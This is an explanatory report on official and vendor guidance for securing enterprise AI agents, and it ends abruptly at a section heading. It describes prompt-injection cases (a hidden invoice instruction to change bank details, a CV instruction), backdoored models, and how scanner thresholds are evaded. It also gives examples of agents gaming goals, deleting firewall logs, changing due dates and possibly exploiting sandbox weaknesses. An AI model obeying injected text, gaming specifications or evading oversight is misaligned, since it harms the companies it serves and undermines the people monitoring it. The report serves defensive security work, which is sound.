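# Enterprise guidance on securing generative AI: what it recommends and what the evidence shows

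## How AI enters company software, and where it can be attacked

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or program code in response to a request. Most generative AI products for office work use a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text. Companies now connect these models to email, customer records and payment systems. The connections create security problems that older software did not have, and government agencies, standards bodies and vendors have published advice on these problems. Much of the advice is to know where models and components come from, scan continuously for malicious instructions, and choose software with built-in security controls.

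The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application for a single product. Many products also rely on the same few underlying models, so a weakness in one model can affect many companies that never dealt with its developer.

### The parts of a deployed system

A manufacturing company might have an AI accounts assistant that reads emails from suppliers, looks up the matching invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to approve.

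The application is built around a model, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the application has to supply everything relevant each time, and all of it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The system prompt usually comes first. It holds the developer's standing instructions, here to match every invoice to a purchase order and to draft payments only for goods received. The clerk's request and the retrieved documents come next. The retrieved documents are the emails and invoice records that the application fetches because they are relevant to the request.

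A tool is a function that the model can call. The accounts assistant has tools for searching the mailbox, querying the invoice database and creating a draft payment. To call a tool, the model outputs text that names it and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and puts the result into the context for the next round. A language model that can take actions through tools is called an agent. Each tool needs credentials, which are the passwords or digital keys that give access to the mailbox, the database or the payment system. These credentials set the limit on what the assistant can do, whatever instructions its system prompt contains.

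David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, suggests that companies may need to log the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several tries, and failed calls can reveal them early. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that agent logs grow large and repetitive and that tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. IBM's *Securing Generative AI Solutions*, an architecture guide from January 2025, places monitoring at several points, including on the results that databases return, and adds a component that compares the logs of the separate parts.

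### Three routes to harm

The accounts assistant can be dangerous from the day it is installed if someone has tampered with one of its parts. NIST describes pre-trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase sets off, and cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Scanning the model's files for known software vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but NIST says finding this kind of poisoning requires new methods. The tampered part may also be a minor tool. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent, similar to the accounts assistant, with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate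 because the actions run under a trusted identity.

An email can do similar damage even when no component has been compromised. Someone posing as a supplier emails an invoice with text, hidden from the clerk, that directs the assistant to use different bank details. The application fetches the email and places it in the model's context. If the model follows the hidden text, it uses valid credentials to draft a payment to the attacker. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. NIST notes that the same method could make an email assistant forward private messages or send the malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts.

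The assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a manager tells it to make sure no invoice is overdue by Friday. It could meet the target by drafting payments for goods that never arrived or, if the database tool permits it, by changing the due dates. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets a goal as written but defeats its purpose. Its example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots.

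These routes call for different defences. Provenance, a checkable record of where a component came from and how it changed, helps against the tampered component but not the email. A scanner, software that inspects text for suspected prompt injection, might catch the email but not the manager's request, which contains no injection. Limits on what the payment tool will accept reduce the damage in all three cases, unless the payment tool is the tampered component.

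### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection works because the system prompt, the clerk's request and the supplier's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. NIST traces many weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

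Parameterised queries cure SQL injection. The programmer fixes the command in advance, so the database engine can only treat the visitor's text as a value. David C agrees with NIST about the flaw in language models, but argues that comparing it to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent cure. A model only predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks one token as an instruction and another as information. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that a less privileged outsider can get it to misuse.

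Developers put tags around each passage in a model's input to mark it as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and suppliers train models to give these sources different degrees of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how the tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag was present. Because the wording was the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. But when they applied it to injected text, it identified the role whose style the text imitated rather than the role on its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

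So labelling an email as outside material does not guarantee that the accounts assistant's model will process it that way. The model may still refuse a hidden instruction because the instruction resembles attacks seen in training. Ye and colleagues distinguish recognising a familiar attack from understanding where text came from, and consider such recognition unreliable against attacks that look unfamiliar.

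NIST classifies prompt injections by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, for example a clerk who types instructions meant to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the system later fetches, and the user is often the victim. David C illustrates the indirect form with software that scores job applications. A candidate with no access to the software can hide an instruction in a CV that leads the model to recommend an interview.

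A company knows its clerks and can restrict their rights or discipline them, but anyone with the accounts department's address can send it an email. If the department's AI assistant follows an instruction in that email, it does so with its own credentials. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Strictly applied, the rule would stop the assistant from drafting a payment after reading a supplier's email, which is most of its job. This conflict between security and usefulness causes much of the difficulty in designing permissions for agents.

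### Three meanings of "built-in"

Agencies and vendors often recommend built-in controls or guardrails without specifying where these sit. The phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

A control may exist only in the model's weights. For example, the supplier trains the model to prioritize instructions in the system prompt over instructions in an email. The model then tends to do this, more reliably with some texts than others, but the company cannot read the rule or check that the model will keep following it.

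Other controls are vendor defaults, which the supplier builds around the model. Microsoft mentions "built-in safety systems" in its Azure OpenAI Service and Security Copilot, in a passage about filtering harmful text entering or leaving the model. Its *Describe the shared responsibility model* also lists "built-in content filtering" among the AI platform's controls. Suppliers may let customers adjust some of these controls, so two customers of the same product can have different protection. Many filters are themselves language models. NIST cautions that attackers can defeat these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

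The third arrangement is a rule in application code. For example, the payment tool could compare the bank account in every draft with the account on file for that supplier and reject any mismatch. Because this control is outside the model, it applies whatever the model outputs. But it covers only what its author anticipated, so an inflated invoice payable to the supplier's real account would pass.

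A sentence in the system prompt that forbids payments to new accounts is more text for the model to process, and it works only as far as training makes the model obey it. Published guidance does not always distinguish such written instructions from restrictions enforced in software. The Australian Signals Directorate puts written "do-not-do" rules, API restrictions and machine-learning filters in a single list of guardrails and constraints. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses "built-in guardrails" to describe safety prompts, which are also text.

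### Who controls what

How much choice a company has among these controls depends on how it obtains the model. It can buy a hosted assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the supplier runs the whole application. It can build its own application that calls a supplier's hosted model through a programming interface. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on machines it owns or rents. CoSAI divides the work roughly as follows.

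| Part of the system | Hosted assistant | Model called through an interface | Open-weight model run by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier | Supplier; the company evaluates and selects | Company procures it and answers for its safety |
| System prompt | Supplier | Company | Company |
| Retrieved documents | Supplier | Shared | Company |
| Prompts for calling tools | Supplier | Supplier of the agent platform | Company |
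| Filters and other guardrails | Supplier | Supplier provides basic ones; the company adds its own | Company |
| Data governance | Company | Company | Company |

When a hosted assistant retrieves documents such as emails, the supplier controls the software that fetches them, the company decides which mailboxes to connect, and outsiders write the emails.

Microsoft's terms are similar. Microsoft is responsible for operating the full application stack in Copilot, and shares responsibility for design, tuning and integration with customers of its Azure AI platform. Under every arrangement, Microsoft says, the customer remains responsible for data, devices, accounts and access management. A company that buys a hosted accounts assistant therefore hands over most of the technical work but still decides which systems the assistant may access.

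Microsoft, which sells hosted assistants, advises companies to start with them because they require the least expertise. CoSAI lists drawbacks including limited visibility into the model's behaviour and dependence on the supplier's safety systems. A company that runs an open-weight model controls the whole application but has to build every filter and monitor itself. Attackers can also study the same public weights, and NIST notes that some attacks they develop this way also work on closed models.

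CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. The model's developer is accountable for how susceptible the model is and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the platform supplier for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another. The application's developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident plan. CoSAI aims to have exactly one accountable party for each component, although its matrix marks many of the customer's duties as "shared". Accountability also depends on how much the system does without human approval. When a clerk approves every payment, the application's developer has to make the approval step work. If the assistant paid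 invoices alone, the supplier of the agent platform would share accountability for its behaviour.

CoSAI leaves liability for losses to law and contracts. It cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to showing that a defence causes an improvement, because researchers can switch it on and off and keep the rest fixed. They measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and often the utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. The results depend heavily on which attacks are used. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may fail against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. NIST warns that current evaluations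 may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find, and the Australian Signals Directorate says that small differences in wording can change results.

Researchers also survey the public registries where developers publish models and tools, and count how many entries contain malicious code or lack a record of origin. These counts measure how common a weakness is, but not how often anyone exploits it. Case reports show that a working system was attacked or that an agent in one went beyond what it was meant to do, and some are detailed enough to identify the control that failed. They can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or unpublished.

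Surveys, breach statistics and insurance claims cover far more companies and can relate security controls to money lost. But companies with more controls also tend to differ in other ways, such as size, budget and staff skill, and any of these could explain smaller losses.

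## What official and corporate guidance recommends

The main series of official advice on securing AI systems began in 2023 with the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, produced by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The UK government later wrote a voluntary code of practice. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, both documents formed the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI published it first as a technical specification in April 2025 and then as a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and apply to all kinds of AI systems.

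In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance specific to AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved or intended.

The NCSC said that formal guidance would eventually replace the interim advice. That guidance seems not to have appeared by late November. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, published that month, still cites the August advice. The NCSC did publish something on 24 November, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* shows that it concerns attackers who use agents to break into companies. NIST and two other US agencies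 also issued incident practices in October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes lists of the main risks. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for language-model applications, and a newer list covers agents. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using OWASP's material to work out how someone might attack a system, but warns that the 2025 list may miss attacks specific to agents.

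### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented organisation. One category is privilege risks, which come from giving an agent too much access. The example is the procurement agent from the previous section, which an attacker hijacked through a minor tool. The damage was possible because the organisation had given the agent broad access to reduce friction, checked its permissions only at installation, and let other agents come to trust its actions.

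Design and configuration risks come from how a company puts the system together. In the second scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets using another company's scheduling component, whose privileges nobody reviewed properly. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on authorisation decisions made at start-up, so it can call account-management functions that should need fresh permission each time. It is also poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

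The agencies count both misunderstood goals and deliberate manipulation as behaviour risks. Their example is an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. Removing its write access to logs, as the agencies recommend elsewhere in the document, would have prevented the deletion without affecting the patching.

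Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another. For example, a small fault in how several agents hand over tasks makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true, and one selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. The last category, accountability, concerns tracing errors after they occur. Several agents might, for instance, together approve a payment wrongly and leave logs too fragmented to establish which of them caused the error.

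The document contains no measurements and names no real incidents. Its scenarios help readers follow a failure from one step to the next and see where a control might interrupt it. But a company can't use them to estimate how likely the failure is, or whether the control would stop an attacker trying to bypass it. The agencies themselves describe current methods for evaluating agent security as so limited that reliable validation is "nearly impossible".

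### How much to delegate

The agencies' broadest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. A company that goes ahead should start with limited access and extend it in stages, evaluating continuously to decide when to expand or reduce it.

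Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* covers the NCSC's summary of the joint document. In that summary, the NCSC says an agent is not ready for deployment if the company cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. It also wants the company to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

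The Australian Signals Directorate sets no threshold for low risk. It recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which leaves the judgement to the company. An accounts assistant that drafts payments for a clerk might count as low-risk, because the clerk can reject a draft, but it would be hard to say the same of one that paid invoices on its own. The same document also gives rules for "high stakes actions", which should have the agreement of several agents as well as a person's approval. A reader could take these rules as a precaution in case agents go beyond low-risk work, or as permission to use agents for more than the opening advice allows.

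The NCSC signed the joint guidance in May. Its August advice, as Turner describes it in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is mainly for organisations whose agents will act with considerable autonomy. Unlike the May guidance, it first has the company decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it will accept, then choose controls to match. The NCSC acknowledges that some agents have access to a business's live systems and make decisions with little or no human intervention. The August advice is more practical for companies that already run such agents, but it is also more permissive, because a company with a high tolerance for risk can justify uses that the May guidance would exclude.

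### Permissions and isolation

The official documents agree most closely on least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its task needs, and only for as long as necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that every agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that companies refuse access to any agent missing from a central register. Credentials should expire when the job ends. For a privileged action, the agent should obtain a credential at the moment of use and prove its identity again before every call. A central service, the policy decision point, should check each request against the company's rules.

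For the procurement agent, this would mean checking every request instead of checking once at installation. But the attacker in that scenario acts through the agent's own trusted identity. If the only condition is that the agent is allowed to approve payments, the attacker's request passes every time. Frequent checks help when the permissions are narrow, for example when the agent may approve only payments below a certain amount to suppliers already on file.

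Biometric Update says the May guidance went further than the August advice by calling for these checks on every action. The NCSC's August recommendations focused more on confining the agent. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files, machines and networks they can reach. Network access should be off by default, with an allowlist for the connections the agent needs. Where an allowlist is not precise enough, a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic, can hold unexpected communications until a person approves them. A proxy can also add a password or key to the agent's requests, so the agent never handles these credentials. The accounts assistant could not then leak the password to the payment system, although an attacker could still misuse any request the proxy lets through.

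The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no external network access and uses a model hosted on site. A similar scale for computing runs from sharing a machine with other work to using dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, so it advises several layers of isolation and regular checks on their configuration.

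The guidance hardly discusses the drawbacks of these restrictions. An accounts assistant with no outside connection cannot read new emails from suppliers, and a locally hosted model requires the extra work described earlier. Most office agents would therefore fall somewhere in the middle of the NCSC's scale, and their protection would depend on how carefully someone maintains the allowlist.

The May guidance is less strict about isolation, which companies should apply "where possible". ETSI requires developers to keep separate environments for building and tuning models but has no equivalent rule for agents in use. It does limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function needs, and it requires someone to assess the risk of granting them.

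### Filters and built-in safeguards

Official guidance emphasises permissions more than scanners for prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends scanners as part of input management, where it says that strong controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks to language-model applications. It recommends checking and cleaning all inputs, filtering for prompt injection, analysing the meaning of inputs for malicious instructions, and confirming that the system has understood the user's intent before it acts. The directorate does not quantify "partially" or specify which risks remain.

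The agencies want security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls, because a filter on the user's request alone would miss text hidden in a supplier's invoice. Companies should check tools' responses too, because these can contain instructions to the model. The agencies also suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with company policy before the first agent carries them out. If the second agent uses a language model, an attacker may be able to mislead it in the same way. NIST has pointed out this weakness in model-based filters.

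The NCSC's summary of the May document does not mention filters. Infosecurity Magazine lists eight practices from it, including least privilege, temporary credentials, supply-chain checks, monitoring and incident planning, but not input scanning. According to Turner, the August advice includes classifiers among the extra safeguards for cases where failure would do more damage than the company is prepared to accept. These safeguards also include "deterministic provers", software that applies fixed logic to check whether an action meets a stated condition.

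ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from older software, but none of its provisions requires a scanner for it. Developers and operators have to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs when designing the model, and ensure that systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". David C of the NCSC has argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, which makes the second requirement difficult to meet if "withstand" means blocking every attack. ETSI accepts elsewhere that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk after controls are in place. A more workable reading is that the system as a whole should limit the harm when an attack gets through.

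The August advice is clearest on built-in safeguards. Mascellino reports that organisations should not rely solely on protections in the underlying model or agent framework, because attackers can bypass them and they may be too weak for higher-risk uses. The warning applies to two of the arrangements described earlier, safeguards trained into the model and defaults set by the vendor. A company with a higher-risk use therefore has to add its own controls.

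The NCSC applies similar reasoning to written instructions. It advises telling the agent what to achieve, what it may do and when to stop and ask, but warns, in a line Turner quotes, "do not rely on prompting alone". One reason is that during a long task, software may compress earlier parts of the conversation to fit the context window, and a constraint can be lost. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, which addresses this loss but doesn't stop an attacker's text from overriding them. The joint guidance recommends "declarative safety contracts" that agents cannot override. Only software outside the model could guarantee this, but the guidance doesn't explain whether the contracts are enforced that way or are text in a prompt.

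### Knowing the components

The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to check that every outside component is up to date and from a trusted source, to keep a register of these components, and to let agents use only approved versions of approved tools. It is strict about agents because attackers publish malicious tools under names that match or resemble real ones, and some agents load new software packages while they run. An agent may also choose a tool because of its description, and the agencies say agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They therefore recommend a plain, standard format for tool descriptions, which older software did not need.

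For procurement, the agencies refer buyers to two CISA documents on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. They list a G7 document on bills of materials for AI only under further reading. A buyer who follows the main text could therefore get a thorough list of software libraries but little information about the model or its training data.

ETSI asks for more detail and distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers, operators and those who control the data to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. It also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, for model components they share. Developers are further required to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and ETSI recommends that they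 include the web address and date. ETSI reasons that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. The record will not prevent poisoning, but it lets a developer check later whether a source known to be poisoned went into the model.

ETSI also allows an operator to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it can justify the decision in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. The operator must then assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with users. Operators and developers must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which takes time but does not rely on the supplier's claims.

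The joint guidance makes no such exception and requires trusted sources, but it does not define "trusted". A model from a well-known company could qualify with no public record of its training data, while ETSI would expect a written explanation. Which document is stricter therefore depends on the component.

NIST has separate advice for model developers in SP 800-218A. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes this document as a profile of secure software practices that identifies the model artifacts most important for security and good ways to protect them. A company that only buys a finished assistant can do little of this work itself, but it can ask the supplier how it does this work.

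### Monitoring and human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to monitor an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to raise an alert or pause the agent when its behaviour departs from the usual pattern. It also advises them to compare the agent's stated intentions with its actions, use several independent monitoring systems, and keep agents from writing to the logs, since a compromised agent could otherwise remove evidence of what it did.

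According to Turner, the NCSC's August advice is that companies should combine transcripts of an agent's work with proxy and network records, and make logs impossible to alter where they can. The NCSC suggests running new agents only in office hours at first, when more people are available to intervene. It also encourages companies to make an agent's traffic easy for outsiders to attribute, for instance by using internet addresses traceable to the company. This mainly benefits third parties whose systems the agent might reach by mistake. Companies should also be able to halt an agent at once, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

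ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. A company could meet the requirement by keeping logs that nobody reads until after an incident. Such logs would help investigators but would not stop a fraudulent payment.

The May guidance says that agents must not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. A person should review requests to delete logs before the agent acts on them. In August the NCSC distinguished between systems whose actions people approve beforehand, systems that people monitor and can intervene in, and systems that run with no human review. It recommends keeping human oversight for higher-risk uses, alongside technically enforced controls.

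The agencies concede in the same May document that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In the BBC's *How to stop AI agents going rogue*, David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, says he believes human oversight is unlikely to solve the problem because companies cannot add enough people to keep up. He suggests another layer of AI to screen everything entering and leaving the agent. His employer sells security software, and his proposal depends on the kind of filtering that the agencies describe as partial. But his objection to human approval is serious, because a clerk who has to approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them. Requiring approval only for unusual or large payments would reduce the load, provided that ordinary software, not the agent, selects them.

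ETSI recommends building in the means for human oversight, but if a company relies on oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires it to create and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, an "approve" button would hardly be enough for a clerk paying a supplier if the screen did not show that the supplier's bank account had changed.

Secure defaults receive the least attention. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but also that they keep some functions running when others fail. These recommendations can conflict, so each company has to decide which functions are safe to continue. Infosecurity Magazine lists secure defaults and temporary credentials among practices "defined by" the ETSI standard, but the standard's provisions mention neither.

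### The recommendations compared

The table covers the three main documents, and its third column gives the support the May guidance offers for each practice. The NCSC cited recent incidents as the reason for its August advice as a whole, but neither Turner nor Mascellino reports an incident or measurement behind a particular control. ETSI lists other publications under most of its principles but offers no evidence that the practices work, so all its entries are based on assertion.

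| Practice | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Support in the May guidance | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | ETSI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Verify sources, keep a register, approve tools and versions | Invented scenarios | Not reported | Required: inventory, hashes, origin of public training data |
| Scanning | Prompt-injection filters; controls wherever data enters or leaves | Assertion | Classifiers as an extra where risk is high | Required: checks and sanitisation of inputs; no scanner named |
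| Least privilege | Minimum access, expiring credentials, a check on each request | Invented scenarios | Separate identity, minimum permissions, short-lived credentials | Required: only the permissions the function needs |
| Monitoring | Continuous, including internal processes | Invented scenarios | Near real time, with protected logs | Logging required; analysis recommended |
| Human approval | Before any high-impact action | Assertion | Oversight for higher-risk uses | Means of oversight recommended |
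| Secure defaults | Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Assertion | Network access denied by default | No provision |

The May guidance recommends more than 100 practices but does not rank them, so a company with a small security team must decide for itself whether to spend its first month on filters, permissions or a component register. Excessive access contributes to the first three scenarios, which is weak evidence for starting with permissions, because the agencies invented the scenarios, presumably to illustrate such points.

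### Vendors' part in the guidance

Technology suppliers publish their own guides, and official standards also draw on their work. ETSI cites nine publications for its principle on monitoring. Four involve suppliers: Amazon's adoption framework for customers of its cloud service AWS, a Cisco framework, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software, and a World Economic Forum framework written with IBM. The other five come from OWASP and public bodies. Suppliers know their systems well, and their advice may be sound. But they also earn money when customers buy more cloud services, monitoring or guardrails, so their agreement that a control is necessary is weaker evidence than an independent test of it.

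The same caution applies to IBM's advice on monitoring and Microsoft's preference for hosted assistants. Neither recommendation is unreasonable, but a company should consider simpler alternatives, such as giving the assistant access to fewer systems.

Vendors also use official guidance to sell products. Biometric Update describes a gateway from the British company FIOR that checks an agent's identity and permissions before allowing an action, much as the May guidance recommends. The security company NCC Group assessed 72 claims about the product using an NCSC method and found none unmet, though it had doubts about one area, accessibility. This gives buyers some assurance that the gateway works as described, but the assessment did not cover whether companies that install it suffer fewer or smaller losses.

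FIOR argues that inventories, written policies and monitoring after the event cannot stop an unauthorised action in real time. This argument favours FIOR's own product, but the difference between the recommended practices is real. Component registers and logs help a company choose components and investigate incidents, while a permission check can refuse an unauthorised payment before it is made.

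### What is voluntary and what is law

Almost all of this guidance is voluntary. In *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC describes itself as part of government but "not a policy department or a regulator". The joint guidance of May 2026 includes a notice that its material is general and not legal advice.

ETSI's standard uses the word "shall", but companies have to meet its requirements only if they claim conformity or accept them in a contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but that deadline didn't apply to companies. Contracts that include the requirements may become common, because ETSI requires developers and operators to carry out due diligence on outside providers and recommends making sure that those providers follow the standard too. A large customer that adopts it can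 therefore pass its terms down to suppliers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Software that scores job applications is on the list, so the hidden instruction in a CV described earlier will become a legal as well as a technical concern for the software's provider. An ordinary accounts assistant would probably not count as high-risk. ETSI explains how the roles in its standard correspond to those in the Act, but does not claim that following the standard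 satisfies Article 15.

The most detailed US guidance for companies that use AI is still unfinished. NIST is preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. Many organisations already follow the catalogue, and federal agencies have to. An overlay selects the relevant controls, modifies or adds to them, and fills in values the catalogue leaves open. With these overlays, a security team could handle an AI system through the same procedures as its other software.

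NIST plans five overlays in its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The project's web page records a change of name on 20 October 2026; the abbreviation was previously COSAiS. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term does not indicate how capable a system is.

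By early December, the page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026 for only one of the five, predictive AI. NIST's examples of predictive AI include credit decisions and job applicant screening. The page had no outline for generative assistants or agents, so a company that wants to apply SP 800-53 to its accounts assistant has to choose and adapt the controls itself.

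## Experiments on prompt-injection scanners and resistance trained into models

The agencies recommend scanners and warn companies not to rely on a model's own safeguards, but they don't give a detection rate for the scanners or a failure rate for the safeguards. Researchers have measured both in controlled experiments.

### How a scanner works

A company would protect the accounts assistant from hidden instructions by putting a scanner between the mailbox and the model. The application fetches a supplier's email, sends the text to the scanner and waits for the result before adding the email to the model's context. The company can also scan the clerk's request on its way in or the model's reply on its way out.

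The simplest scanners look for phrases on a list. David C advises caution with such lists because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Classifiers are more flexible. They are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks, and they score new text by how closely it resembles the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three such classifiers, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, which differ only slightly in size and training data.

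A developer then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the application treats text as an attack. One way is to run the classifier on labeled texts and count, at each possible threshold, the attacks it catches and the harmless texts it flags. Suppose a crude hidden instruction scores 0.97, a security newsletter that quotes an attack scores 0.80 and an ordinary invoice scores 0.02. A threshold of 0.9 catches the instruction and lets the other two through. If an attacker rewords the instruction so that it scores 0.75, the developer has to lower the threshold below 0.75 to catch it, which also blocks the newsletter.

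The application can reject a flagged document, delete the suspicious part, or let the document through and alert someone. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, split each document into sentences, scored them separately and deleted those the classifier flagged. They also tested DataFilter, a language model that reads the user's request alongside the document and removes injected instructions. The request helps because "Pay this invoice" is suspicious if the user asked for a summary, but not if the user asked for a payment.

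Some scanners test how a text affects a model instead of how the text looks. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspect text along with a trivial task, repeating a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If a tool call from the first run appears again, the document probably caused it, since the second run didn't include the user's request. The second run takes extra computing for every task.

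Continuous scanning, as vendors and agencies recommend it, means running the scanner on every document and tool response throughout a task. An assistant that reads an email, opens the attachment and queries the invoice database would need three scans for one payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes such an arrangement in many of the company's products, where software inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In some products, a second classifier can also block dangerous tool calls. Continuous scanning closes gaps in coverage, but it doesn't stop an attack that the classifier scores as harmless, because the classifier gives the same text the same score every time.

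### How developers train models to resist injection

A developer can also try to train the model itself to ignore instructions in outside material. The developer takes an ordinary task, such as summarising an email, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the email. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the summary and less likely to follow the inserted instruction. After many such examples, the model is less likely to follow instructions in documents. Two research defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train models on simulated attacks in this way.

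A company that deploys a model trained to resist prompt injection has nothing to install, and the training does not delete text from the company's documents. But the model may ignore a hidden instruction without reporting it, so the company may never learn that someone is targeting its accounts department.

Ye and colleagues distinguish recognising a familiar attack from understanding where text came from. Training on simulated attacks may teach only the first. Nasr and colleagues compare the problem to earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of doctored images soon failed against images doctored in new ways. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

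### The case that there is no complete fix

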